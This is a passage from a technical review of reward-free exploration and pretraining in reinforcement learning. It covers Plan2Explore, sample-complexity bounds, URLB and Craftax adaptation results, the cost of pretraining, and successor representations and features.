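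The world model starts from colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder network turns each image into a list of features, h_t. One image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the model also maintains a recurrent latent state s_t, a summary that it updates at every step from the previous summary. It learns to make this update in two ways, with and without the new image:

q(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, h_t)

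p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

A decoder network is trained to reconstruct the image from s_t, which forces s_t to keep what is visible. A second term in the training objective pulls the two updates towards each other, so that p learns to predict what q will infer once the image arrives. After training, p can run by itself, repeatedly computing the next latent state from the current one and an action, without generating any images.

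To train in imagination, the agent takes latent states from its stored experience, lets a policy network choose actions, and runs p forward for a number of steps. A value network estimates the reward that would follow the end of the sequence. The agent then traces how each action affects later rewards back through the model, and adjusts the policy to raise the predicted total reward. Because latent states are small, the agent can simulate thousands of sequences in parallel.

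The intrinsic reward comes from five small networks, separate from the world model, that each take s_t and a_t and predict the next image features h_{t+1}. If μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ̄ the average of all five, the reward is

D(s_t, a_t) = (1/4) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)².

Sekar and colleagues justify this formula with information theory. An ideal exploring agent would maximize its expected information gain, which is how much it expects to learn about the correct parameters of its model from the next observation. This equals the total uncertainty about the observation minus the part due to noise. They model the noise as the same everywhere, so the agent only has to maximize the total uncertainty. That has no convenient formula, so they use the spread of the five predictions instead. The reward therefore approximates information gain, and it accounts only for the average outcome of an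 action, not for how widely outcomes vary.

The exploration phase is a loop:

```
repeat:
    train the world model on all stored experience
    train the five predictors on the same experience
    train the exploration policy in imagination, with disagreement as its reward
    run that policy in the environment and store what happens
```

The reward changes with each pass. Once the agent has visited a place and the predictors have trained on the data from it, their predictions for it converge, so the policy has to go elsewhere to find reward.

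When a task arrives, the agent receives a reward function and uses it to label its stored experience with rewards. A reward predictor learns to estimate those labels from the latent state, and a new task policy trains in imagination on the estimated rewards. In the zero-shot test, the agent then performs the task. In the few-shot test, it also adds the new episodes to its store and repeats the process. The zero-shot agent gets much more information about the reward than Tolman's rats did, because it learns the reward for everything it has seen, while the rats learned from one visit to a food box.

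### The 2020 results

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or making a two-legged figure walk. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the maximum score is 1,000. They mainly compared Plan2Explore with the original Dreamer agent, which learned the same type of world model but received the task reward from the start. All agents worked from images, and each result is an average over three runs.

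The zero-shot scores below cover 20 tasks and come after 3.5 million unrewarded steps. The few-shot scores cover eight tasks and come after 1 million unrewarded steps, then 150,000 steps (150 episodes) with the reward. Dreamer had the same total number of steps in each case.

| How the agent collected its experience | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
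| Prediction error as the reward | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore, which explored without seeing the reward, reached 81 percent of Dreamer's average score in the zero-shot test and 92 percent in the few-shot test. The paper's claim that it "almost matches" an agent with access to rewards fits the few-shot result better. The zero-shot average also includes some failures. Plan2Explore scored 183 to Dreamer's 921 on making a four-legged body walk, and 67 to Dreamer's 438 on the harder version of a reaching task.

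Exploring without the reward worked better on some tasks. When the task was to make a one-legged hopper hop, Plan2Explore beat Dreamer by 433 to 337 in the zero-shot test and by 307 to 163 in the few-shot test. A plausible reason is that the hopper gets almost no reward until it can hop, so the reward gives the agent little guidance early on.

How well random exploration worked depended on the body being controlled. It scored below 1 on running with a simulated cheetah, where Plan2Explore scored 784. But on all three tasks in which a robotic finger turns an object, random exploration gave better zero-shot results than Plan2Explore, and on two of them it also beat Dreamer. Presumably, random movements make the finger hit the object often enough for the world model to learn how it turns, but almost never make the cheetah run.

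The evidence that disagreement works better than prediction error is weaker than the average scores suggest. Prediction error had the higher zero-shot score on eight of the 20 tasks, and about half of Plan2Explore's average lead came from the pendulum alone, where it scored 793 and prediction error scored 57. The simulated physics is also deterministic, so these tasks hardly test resistance to noise, the main argument for disagreement. Planning ahead seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward. In the few-shot test, the full agent scored 644, while a version with the same disagreement reward that could not plan more than one step beyond its stored experience scored 259.

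Sekar and colleagues also tested whether experience from one task transfers to others. They trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward, then used its world model to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. On all three tasks, these policies did about as badly as policies trained with a model built from random movement. Plan2Explore, which had explored with the same body but no task, did well on all four. Dreamer's data came largely from a cheetah learning to run forward, so its model had little information about other movements. The reward may also have affected which features the model kept. A later ablation of DreamerV3 examined that possibility separately.

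*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) uses the same approach in a driving simulator, combining disagreement-based exploration with DreamerV3. The agent explores one town for 500,000 steps without computing or storing a task reward. It then has 10,000 steps to learn lane following or collision avoidance while its model of how the world changes stays frozen. Khanzada and Kwon report good transfer to a second town, but their "zero-shot" test runs the exploration policy there, so it measures how well that policy handles new streets, not how well the agent performs a newly specified task.

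### The price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues formalized the question of how much extra experience an agent needs if it doesn't know the reward in advance. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. In the exploration phase, the agent runs some number of episodes without seeing rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act, but it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1, possibly chosen adversarially. It must return a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, and its stored data must be good enough to do this for every reward function. The quantity to minimize is the number of exploration episodes.

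Their algorithm needs about

S²AH⁵ / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². If the agent knows the reward from the start, about SAH²/ε² is enough. Not knowing it therefore multiplies the cost by the number of states: for 100 states and 4 actions, S²A is 40,000 and SA is 400.

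The extra factor arises because a single reward function requires much less knowledge of the environment. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, each with a probability of 1 percent, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If 50 of the rooms contain a reward and those rooms were chosen independently of the agent's data, its estimate of the chance of reward will typically be off by about 0.005, because the errors for individual rooms mostly cancel out. But an opponent who has seen the agent's estimates can put rewards only in the rooms whose probability the agent overestimates. The errors then add up to about 0.04, eight times as large. Error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so bringing it back down to 0.005 takes about 64 times as many tries, a factor roughly equal to the number of rooms.

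The algorithm ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the total reward. For each of the other states, it learns policies that get there as reliably as possible, then collects data by picking at random from all these policies. This takes far less data than Jin and colleagues could guarantee for an earlier method, which instead spreads visits as evenly as possible. Their bound on the data that method needs grows with S⁵.

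Later work has settled most of what Jin and colleagues left open. By 2021, others had lowered the upper bound to S²AH³/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) then proved a lower bound that matches it, up to logarithmic factors, for environments whose transitions can differ from one step of the episode to the next. In these environments, an agent that has to be ready for every possible reward therefore can't avoid the S² factor.

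Few agents have to be ready for every possible reward, though. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the extra factor of S to this requirement. If the reward comes from a reasonably small set fixed before exploration, a cost proportional to S is enough for small ε, even though the agent doesn't see the reward while it explores. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an easier case, in which the agent has a list of M reward functions from the start and must learn a good policy for each. Their algorithm needs about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes, and their lower bound is

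SAH³ × min{log M, S} / ε².

For 1,000 tasks, log M is about 7. With 100 states, log M doesn't reach S until the list has about 10⁴³ tasks. The full amount of exploration is therefore needed only when an opponent chooses the task or the list of tasks is too long for anyone to write down. A designer with a few hundred plausible tasks in mind needs much less.

All these results assume that the agent can recognize each state and return to a fresh start after every episode, and that knowing about one state gives no information about another. The last assumption is badly wrong for images. If every possible 64 by 64 pixel image counted as a state, S² would be astronomically large, yet Plan2Explore learned useful models in 1,000 to 3,500 episodes because neural networks generalize between similar images. The bounds don't measure how well networks will generalize. There are results for some simpler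 kinds of generalization. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that the penalty for not knowing the reward disappears in environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features.

### Reward-free means free of task reward

Jin and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy that reaches a given state at a given step by assigning a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then running an ordinary reinforcement-learning method on that reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) defines an "exploration-driven reward function" from the agent's uncertainty and has the agent maximize it. Even in the mathematical theory, then, a reward-free agent usually follows a reward, but not one that comes from a task.

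The world model in Plan2Explore doesn't learn to predict the intrinsic reward. Keller and colleagues take the same precaution, blocking every direct path from the intrinsic reward to the world model's weights, so the reward can affect the model only through the experience the agent collects. That experience can still strongly affect what the agent is ready to learn. In the zero-shot tests, the agent driven by disagreement scored 183 on four-legged walking and the one driven by prediction error scored 368, though they had the same architecture and number of steps. Their pendulum scores also differed greatly. With three runs per task, some of these differences may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the pendulum result.

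Task information can also enter through signals that are not labeled as rewards. Many games end when the player dies, and Burda and colleagues found that this signal alone can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. They therefore removed the signal and treated death as an ordinary transition. Their agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Khanzada and Kwon's world model, by contrast, learns to predict when an episode will end. If crashes end episodes, the model learns something about collisions before the agent is trained to avoid them.

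The intrinsic reward can also affect behavior after exploration ends. Plan2Explore trains a separate policy for each task, so it carries over only its world model and stored experience. Khanzada and Kwon start the task policy from the exploration policy, so their agent begins a driving task with behavior it learned by seeking disagreement.

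## How quickly pretrained agents adapt once reward appears

When a task arrives, an agent that has explored without one can keep its encoder, its world model, the policy and value networks it trained on the intrinsic reward, and its replay buffer of recorded experience. For a fair test, researchers have to state which of these the agent keeps. For example, if Khanzada and Kwon's driving agent learns a task quickly, it may do so because it kept its exploration policy and could already drive around, regardless of what its world model had learned about streets.

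These parts also depend on reward to different degrees. A value network trained to predict high reward in unfamiliar places will give wrong estimates once the agent is rewarded for standing still, whereas the world model and the recorded steps needn't contain any reward.

A speed-up from pretraining is hard to interpret without a baseline. Comparing the pretrained agent with an untrained one given the same number of rewarded steps shows whether pretraining helps. Comparing it with an agent trained on the task until it stops improving shows how much is left to gain. Both comparisons leave out the pretraining steps, and an agent that needs twenty times fewer rewarded steps can still need as many steps in total when those are included.

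### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Early studies of reward-free pretraining were hard to compare because they used different tasks, learning algorithms and scoring. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) proposed a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It uses three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper. Each has four tasks. The walker has to stand, walk, run or flip, the quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump, and the arm has to reach one of four positions.

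The agent first explores with one body for up to 2 million steps, guided only by an intrinsic reward. It then trains for 100,000 steps with the task reward. Laskin and colleagues also test copies of the agent saved after 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps of exploration, to see whether exploring for longer helps. They divide each final score by the score of an agent trained on the same task for 2 million steps with the task reward, and they consider the benchmark solved when the result is close to 100 percent.

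"URLB: Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark" compared eight intrinsic rewards, all with the same model-free learning algorithm. Each agent started the task with the encoder, policy network and value network from its exploration phase, but with an empty replay buffer. The best agents reached 40 to 70 percent of an expert agent's score. When the agents received exact coordinates instead of images, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. Pretraining helped more clearly with images, which suggests that much of its benefit came from the encoder.

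In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer brought no improvement or made the agent worse. The agents could keep only networks trained to maximize an intrinsic reward. Emptying the buffer discarded their only direct record of what their actions led to, so exploring for longer did not necessarily leave them with more knowledge.

### Keeping the world model

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, repeated the test with DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from images. They tried seven intrinsic rewards and random movement, with the same budgets as before, counted in frames. With a world model, longer exploration improved the average result for every family of intrinsic reward.

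The scores below are averages over the 12 tasks after 100,000 frames with the task reward.

| Agent | Pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, a model-free agent | none | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | none | 28.2% |
| Model-free agent rewarded for disagreement | 2 million frames | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | 2 million frames | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only selected networks | 2 million frames | 83.1% |
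| The same, also planning before each action | 2 million frames | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different intrinsic reward | 2 million frames | 93.6% |

Agents pretrained with Disagreement reached 39.0 percent of baseline performance without a world model and 76.6 percent with one. The first baseline is a model-free expert and the second is Dreamer trained for 2 million frames on each task, but using Dreamer for both would lower the first figure only to about 38 percent.

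Rajeswar and colleagues copied different combinations of the pretrained networks into the agent that would learn the task, to find out which were worth keeping. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the value network consistently lowered performance, as one would expect of a network trained to predict a different reward. Keeping the policy network helped a little with the walker and a lot with the quadruped, but hurt with the arm.

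The difference probably comes from how often each task gives reward. On the walking tasks, the reward changes with almost every movement, so a policy that already moves the body in varied ways quickly finds movements that earn reward. The arm earns reward only near its target. During exploration it had learned to swing far from its starting position, usually away from the target, whereas random movements kept it near the start. When Rajeswar and colleagues shrank the rewarded area, keeping the policy did more harm, which supports this explanation. Their final agent therefore keeps the policy for the walker and the quadruped and discards it for the arm. This works well, but the designer uses some knowledge of the task to decide what the agent carries over.

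Rajeswar and colleagues also added a planner, Dyna-MPC. Before each action, the agent draws 512 random sequences of five actions and adds some suggested by its policy network. It runs them through the world model, picks the 64 with the highest predicted return, and shifts its next random draws towards them. It acts after 12 rounds of this. An ordinary Dreamer agent acts directly on what it learned in imagination, without planning before each action.

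The last gain in the table came from replacing disagreement with Latent Bayesian Surprise. This intrinsic reward measures how far each new image moves the model's estimate of its latent state from what it had predicted.

The average was 93.6 percent, but results varied widely between tasks. The pretrained agent scored 938 on flipping the walker, where the fully trained Dreamer scored 778, but only 642 on making the quadruped run, where Dreamer scored 904. The pretrained agent exceeded 100 percent on three tasks, and capping those scores at 100 percent would lower the average to about 90.

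The agent also needed the rewarded experience it gathered during fine-tuning. In a separate test, Rajeswar and colleagues gave Plan2Explore agents a reward predictor trained on labelled exploration data and had them plan with the pretrained model, without further experience. These zero-shot agents beat a Dreamer agent trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but they generally did much worse than fine-tuned agents. They tended to fall further behind on tasks where fine-tuning changed the model's predictions more (correlation −0.62), so the pretrained models apparently lacked information about the movements those tasks required. The zero-shot agents also had no trained policy and could plan only 15 steps ahead, which may account for part of the gap.

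The benchmark favours world models because the body and its physics stay the same when the reward appears. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore took agents pretrained on the normal bodies and fine-tuned them with delayed actions, noise and altered leg lengths. With 100,000 frames, pretraining still gave an advantage over starting from scratch. With mild or medium changes to the quadruped, the pretrained agent beat a Dreamer agent trained on the altered body for 1 million frames.

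### Keeping the experience

In *Unifying Unsupervised and Offline RL for Fast Adaptation Using World Models*, Khapun and Rosenbaum (2025) found on the same benchmark that unrewarded data is more useful as a source of exploration trajectories than for pretraining a policy. They trained a world model on those trajectories, in effect a compressed replay buffer that can also predict the outcomes of actions the agent never took, and report adaptation ten times faster than with earlier methods. The 2026 journal version makes the milder claim that the main value of unsupervised training lies in the trajectories, "beyond its role in pretraining a policy". This fits the quadruped results better, since the exploration policy did help there.

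A world model isn't always the best use of such data. Sobal and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Offline Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that model-free methods excel when high-quality data is plentiful. Planning with a model did better when data was scarce, layouts varied, or the agent had to combine pieces of several mediocre trajectories. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* reports that simply fine-tuning a pretrained world model failed to speed up learning on many tasks. Its remedy includes rehearsing the old data.

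### A new policy for every task

Keller and colleagues' adaptation tests separate what the agent knows about its environment from what it has learned to do there. The policy network, value network and reward predictor start from random weights when the task arrives. Only the world model and replay buffer carry over, so the agent can't benefit from a well-trained exploration policy. The tests don't show how much the model and the buffer each contribute. The buffer holds up to 500,000 entries, presumably steps, which would be the last tenth of the longest exploration phase.

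The experiments combined each of 24 intrinsic rewards with three ways of training the world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoder's features for the current observation. The agents explored for 1 million steps in each of 25 DeepMind Control tasks, using readings from their own joints. They also explored Craftax Classic, a survival game, for 5 million steps from images. Craftax rewards achievements. Some, such as waking up, can be earned independently, while others require earlier ones, such as obtaining stone before making a stone pickaxe.

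The agent took the zero-shot test before collecting any data specifically for the task. During exploration, Keller and colleagues used the environment's task rewards to train a separate reward predictor, policy and value network, but kept these rewards from affecting the world model or the exploration policy. Because the agent had task-reward information from its whole exploration phase, the test measures whether exploration produced the experience the task requires, not how fast an agent can discover what the task is.

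On body-control tasks, many pretrained agents matched the score of an agent trained on the task from the start. That score is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results, so failures on the hardest tasks have little effect on it. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51 percent of the supervised score, and agents pretrained with many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration.

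Agents that learned from images did well with the walker, so images alone don't explain the gap. Keller and colleagues attribute it to the structure of Craftax, where agents have to remember what they have collected and plan long chains of dependent steps. An agent that has never obtained stone can't learn what stone is used for. This explanation is plausible, but the Craftax agents also had much larger networks and replayed stored experience a sixteenth as often per step as the walker agents.

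### From standing to walking and running

The walker tests asked whether one model could serve several tasks. Agents explored the Stand environment for 1 million steps, then used the resulting world model to train separate policies for standing, walking and running. Keller and colleagues compared them with an agent that had spent its time learning to stand for a reward, and whose model then trained policies for all three tasks in the same way. They measured transfer as

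100 × (J_explored − J_stand) / J_task.

Here J_explored is the score of a policy trained in the exploring agent's model, J_stand that of a policy trained in the standing agent's model, and J_task that of an agent trained on the task itself. J_task is about 956 for standing, 944 for walking and 553 for running. Suppose a running policy scores 400 when trained in the exploring agent's model and 200 when trained in the standing agent's model. The gain is then (400 − 200)/553, or about 36 percent, although 400 is still well below the score of an agent trained to run.

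Curiosity gave the strongest transfer overall, and the best models were nearly as useful for individual tasks as models trained directly on those tasks. The best training method depended on what the agent observed. R2-Dreamer worked well with joint readings, while DreamerV3 worked particularly well with images when the agent explored for curiosity or entropy. Competency rewards did much worse with images.

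Standing, walking and running use the same body and physics, and the exploring agents were never trained on the Stand reward, so for them the experiment tested three rewards in one environment. The agent trained to stand gained little reward by moving once it was upright, so its data probably contained few of the movements needed for running.

Transfer was less complete in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored for 1 million steps and then had to use several objects. After exploring with random network distillation, a form of curiosity, the arm opened a microwave 100 percent of the time. But none of the intrinsic rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20 percent.

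### Learning Craftax with a head start

In the few-shot test, the new policy, value network and reward predictor first trained for 5,000 updates without new experience, while the world model stayed fixed. The reward predictor could learn only from rewards recorded in the replay buffer, so the agent had again learned about the task before its first new step. The agent then collected 500,000 steps of Craftax while all the networks, including the world model, trained on the task reward.

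The best result came from DreamerV3 with an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies how different a state is from those earlier in the episode by how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole history. A rare state therefore brings less reward if the agent has just been there. After 500,000 steps with the task reward, the pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored 5.9. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many.

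These figures come from the best of 72 combinations, so they show what is possible rather than what a designer should expect from a reward chosen in advance. Over nine settings with the walker and Craftax, Never Give Up improved on training from scratch by an average of 23.8 percent of the supervised score. Proto-RL, which rewards states that are far from those already visited, averaged 25.8 percent, and plain prediction error averaged 17.7 percent. The ratio of 6.2 is also approximate, because Keller and colleagues scored the pretrained agent on its preferred actions but took the comparison from a training curve with randomly sampled actions. This may have made ordinary training look slower than it was.

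They suggest that Never Give Up did well because its episodic part adds a memory that works on a different timescale from the world model's. But in their version, the exploration policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the episodic part compares a state only with earlier states in the same sequence. A memory this short can't track a long crafting project, so the episodic part may help for some other reason, such as discouraging the agent from going back and forth.

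### When longer practice in imagination hurts

An agent with a pretrained model can practise in imagination, inside the model, for any number of updates before it takes its first step on a task. Keller and colleagues tested whether this practice helps. Some agents trained a new policy, value network and reward predictor in the fixed model for 5,000 updates, and others did so for 50,000. A third group kept the task networks that had trained alongside the model during exploration, for about 500,000 updates. The results are averages over the seven best intrinsic rewards.

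With the walker and images, more pretraining improved both the zero-shot score and the score after further training. In Craftax, increasing pretraining from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after further training. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score no longer improved, and later adaptation was much worse.

Keller and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the Craftax model, which may predict familiar situations well but predict poorly the transitions that would lead to further achievements. More practice then teaches the policy to exploit what the model already covers. Once the policy is committed to this behaviour, it collects little of the experience that would fill the gaps when it acts in the real game. The walker's model has fewer such gaps because the walker's body obeys the same physics whether it is standing or running.

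The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates supports this explanation better than the 500,000 condition does. The networks trained for 500,000 updates had learned while the model was still changing, so they differed in more than the amount of practice. Another possible explanation is that long training made the networks harder to change. Either way, an agent's score when the reward appears is a poor guide to how well it will keep learning.

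### Carrying over a policy that can learn

An exploration policy starts a new task with the movements it learned while exploring, which helped the walker and the quadruped in the benchmark tests but hurt the arm. The ULEE method, from *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), instead pretrains a policy to find out what a new task requires, and carries over only that policy. The policy uses a transformer network to process its history of observations, actions and rewards over several episodes in the same environment, so it can change its behaviour between episodes without changing its weights.

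During pretraining the agent practises on goals it generates itself. ULEE defines a goal's difficulty as

d = 1 − (success rate over the last K episodes),

so it ignores the early episodes, in which the agent is still exploring. If the agent reaches a goal in three of the last five episodes, for instance, the difficulty is 0.4. A separate search policy earns reward for finding difficult goals, a network estimates how difficult each one is, and the agent practises on goals with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. It therefore avoids goals it always reaches and goals it never reaches.

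Pappalardo tested ULEE on small grid worlds of four or six rooms, in which the agent sees only a 5-by-5 area and some tasks require it to combine objects first. Pretraining used up to 5 billion steps, plus 25 percent more for the search policy. On unseen tasks, ULEE's pretrained policy reached more than twice as many goals in 20 episodes as random behaviour or a policy pretrained with DIAYN, a skill-discovery method. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose to as much as three times its starting level. Episodes last at most 256 steps, so this adaptation took at most 7,680.

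On two of the three sets of tasks, the policy still earned no reward on 60 percent of tasks after adapting. Longer training on the tasks themselves helped. Agents that started from ULEE did better than those that started from scratch for up to 1 billion steps of training on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks.

The designer's definition of a goal also influenced what ULEE learned. Goals defined by the number of each type of object in the grid led to better adaptation than goals defined by the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. The object-count definition fitted the later tasks better, so it helped prepare the agent for them even though the agent received no task reward.

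### Counting the pretraining steps

Suppose that pretraining takes P steps, that a pretrained agent then needs A steps for each task, and that an agent starting from scratch needs B steps to reach the same score. For n tasks, pretraining saves steps if P + nA is less than nB, which means

n > P / (B − A).

In the Craftax test, P is 5 million steps, A is 0.5 million and B is about 3.11 million. For a single task, the pretrained agent uses 5.5 million steps in total, about 77 percent more than the agent without pretraining. Pretraining breaks even at 5 / (3.11 − 0.5), or about 1.9 tasks. The table shows how the saving, in millions of steps, grows with the number of tasks if every task benefits as much as the first.

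| Tasks sharing the pretraining | Steps with pretraining | Steps without | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.11 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.22 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15.55 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 311 | 5.7 |

Two tasks are barely enough, and the factor approaches 6.2 only as the number of tasks grows very large. Tolman and Honzik's rats did better by this standard, because the rats that were first fed late in the experiment needed no extra runs to match those fed throughout.

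The same formula applies to the earlier benchmark. *Unsupervised Model-Based Pre-Training for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), an early workshop version of the work by Rajeswar and colleagues, claims results comparable to task-specific training with "20x less data". That figure compares 100,000 rewarded frames with 2 million, and leaves out the 2 million frames of exploration. With those included, a single task takes 2.1 million frames, so pretraining saves nothing. But the benchmark has four tasks per body, and one exploration phase can serve all four. The total is then 2.4 million frames instead of 8 million, a reduction by a factor of about 3.3. Even this comparison favors the pretrained agent, because its average score was lower than Dreamer's, and Dreamer may have reached that lower score well before 2 million frames.

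ULEE's pretraining has to be divided among many more tasks before the share per task is small. Pretraining and goal search took 6.25 billion steps, or about 3.1 million for each of the 2,048 tasks in the fixed set, while fine-tuning takes about 490,000 steps per task. Divided among all 100,000 tasks that Pappalardo reserved for testing, the share falls to 62,500 steps each. Agents without pretraining had not caught up after 1 billion steps, so B and the break-even point can't be determined from these results.

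However, pretraining saves effort even on a single task if an unrewarded step in Craftax takes less than about 52 percent as much effort as a rewarded one. This could easily be the case if a person has to judge every rewarded step. But that person would also have to judge the rewards recorded in the replay buffer. With up to 500,000 of those and 500,000 new ones, the pretrained agent needs up to 1 million judgements instead of 3.11 million, so the saving is about threefold, not sixfold. The step counts also leave out computing time, including the updates the agent makes in imagination before it starts the task.

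For several tasks, the calculation also assumes that the agent without pretraining starts from scratch each time. In practice, it could reuse the world model from its first task on the second. Keller and colleagues included such an agent in the walker tests, with a model trained on learning to stand, but not in Craftax. If a model trained on one Craftax task speeds up learning on the next, pretraining needs more than two tasks to break even.

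## Successor features: stored predictions reused across tasks

When a reward appears, an agent with a world model still has to plan through the model or practise inside it, which took thousands of updates in the Craftax tests. A successor representation, the table of expected visits that Menezes and colleagues used in their simulation, lets the agent do most of this work before the reward appears. Once the agent knows where the reward is, it computes all its values with one multiplication. Dayan introduced this representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), reasoning that an agent should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them.

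### Counting expected visits

For an agent that follows a policy π, the entry for a starting state s and a later state s′ is

M(s, s′) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t × [s_t = s′].

The bracket is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, so a visit counts for less the later it comes. If R(s′) is the average reward for acting in s′ under the same policy, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ_{s′} M(s, s′) R(s′).

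This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, added up in a different order. The agent first counts its visits to each state and then multiplies each count by that state's reward, rather than adding the rewards along each possible route.

In the four-state corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an agent that always moves right, the complete table is:

| Starting from | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
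| s1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With food worth 1 in s4, the reward vector is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the table by it picks out the last column, so the values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same as the Dyna agent's. If the experimenter moves the food to s3, the table stays the same, but the vector becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the values become 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. The Dyna agent would have to spread this change backward one update at a time.

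### Learning the table without reward

The table obeys a recursion much like the one for values:

M(s, ·) = 1_s + γ Σ_{s′} T(s, s′) M(s′, ·).

Here M(s, ·) is the row for state s, 1_s is a row with a 1 for s and zeros elsewhere, and T(s, s′) is the probability that s′ comes next under the policy. For the table as a whole, this means M = I + γTM, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for M gives

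M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Each power Tⁿ contains the probabilities of being in each state after n steps. In the corridor the series ends after T³, because the episode is over by the fourth step.

An agent that doesn't know T can learn M from its own steps. As Russek and colleagues set out, it uses a temporal-difference update, which moves an old prediction towards what the agent has just observed plus its prediction from the next state:

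M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ].

This rule doesn't use reward, so an agent can learn the table in an empty maze, where a Q-learner learns nothing. But information spreads through the table no faster than values do. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, the row for s1 is (1, 0, 0, 0) after one walk down the corridor and (1, 0.9, 0, 0) after two. The row is complete only after four walks, while a Dyna agent needs one empty walk.

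Eligibility traces remove this delay. The agent keeps a fading record of the states it recently visited and updates all of them at each new step, so a single walk can fill the whole table. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, looked for signs of this in people. Each participant pressed keys to identify 1,500 stimuli, ordered by a random walk on a network, and a faster response suggested that the participant had expected the stimulus. The researchers estimated a parameter λ, which is 0 for a learner that only chains single steps and 1 for one that relies entirely on traces. Their estimates for the three networks in the study were between 0.64 and 0.79. However, a simpler model that tracked how recently each stimulus had appeared predicted reaction times better than the successor representation did, and a combination of the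 two predicted them best.

Russek and colleagues tested an agent with a successor table on a version of Tolman's latent-learning task. The agent first explored a simulated maze at random. The researchers then placed it repeatedly at one location with a reward, much as Seward had placed his rats in a food box. On the agent's first trial from the start of the maze, its values already favored the shortest path. An agent that learned ordinary values and could look one step ahead had no basis for choosing a direction.

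The agent did badly when the maze changed instead of the reward. After it had learned a route, the researchers blocked a passage and let it discover the barrier only from the adjacent square. The agent corrected that square's row, but the rows for earlier squares still included visits beyond the barrier, so on its next trip it would have walked straight towards the blocked passage. An agent with a one-step model would have taken the detour. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes this as a trade-off of storing answers in advance, which makes them quick to look up but accurate for only certain questions. A successor table also takes more space than a table of values, since an environment with 100 states needs 10,000 successor entries but only 100 values.

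### From states to features

Like Dyna's table, a successor table is impractical for camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore predict features instead of states. A feature is a number that describes something about a step, such as whether the agent has just eaten. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

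r = φ · w.

Here φ is the list of d features for the step, w is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The successor features of a state and action are the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect from there under policy π:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the sum, which leaves

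Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

With one feature for each state, ψ is a row of the successor table. For other choices of features, ψ has only d entries, regardless of the number of states, and a neural network can estimate it.

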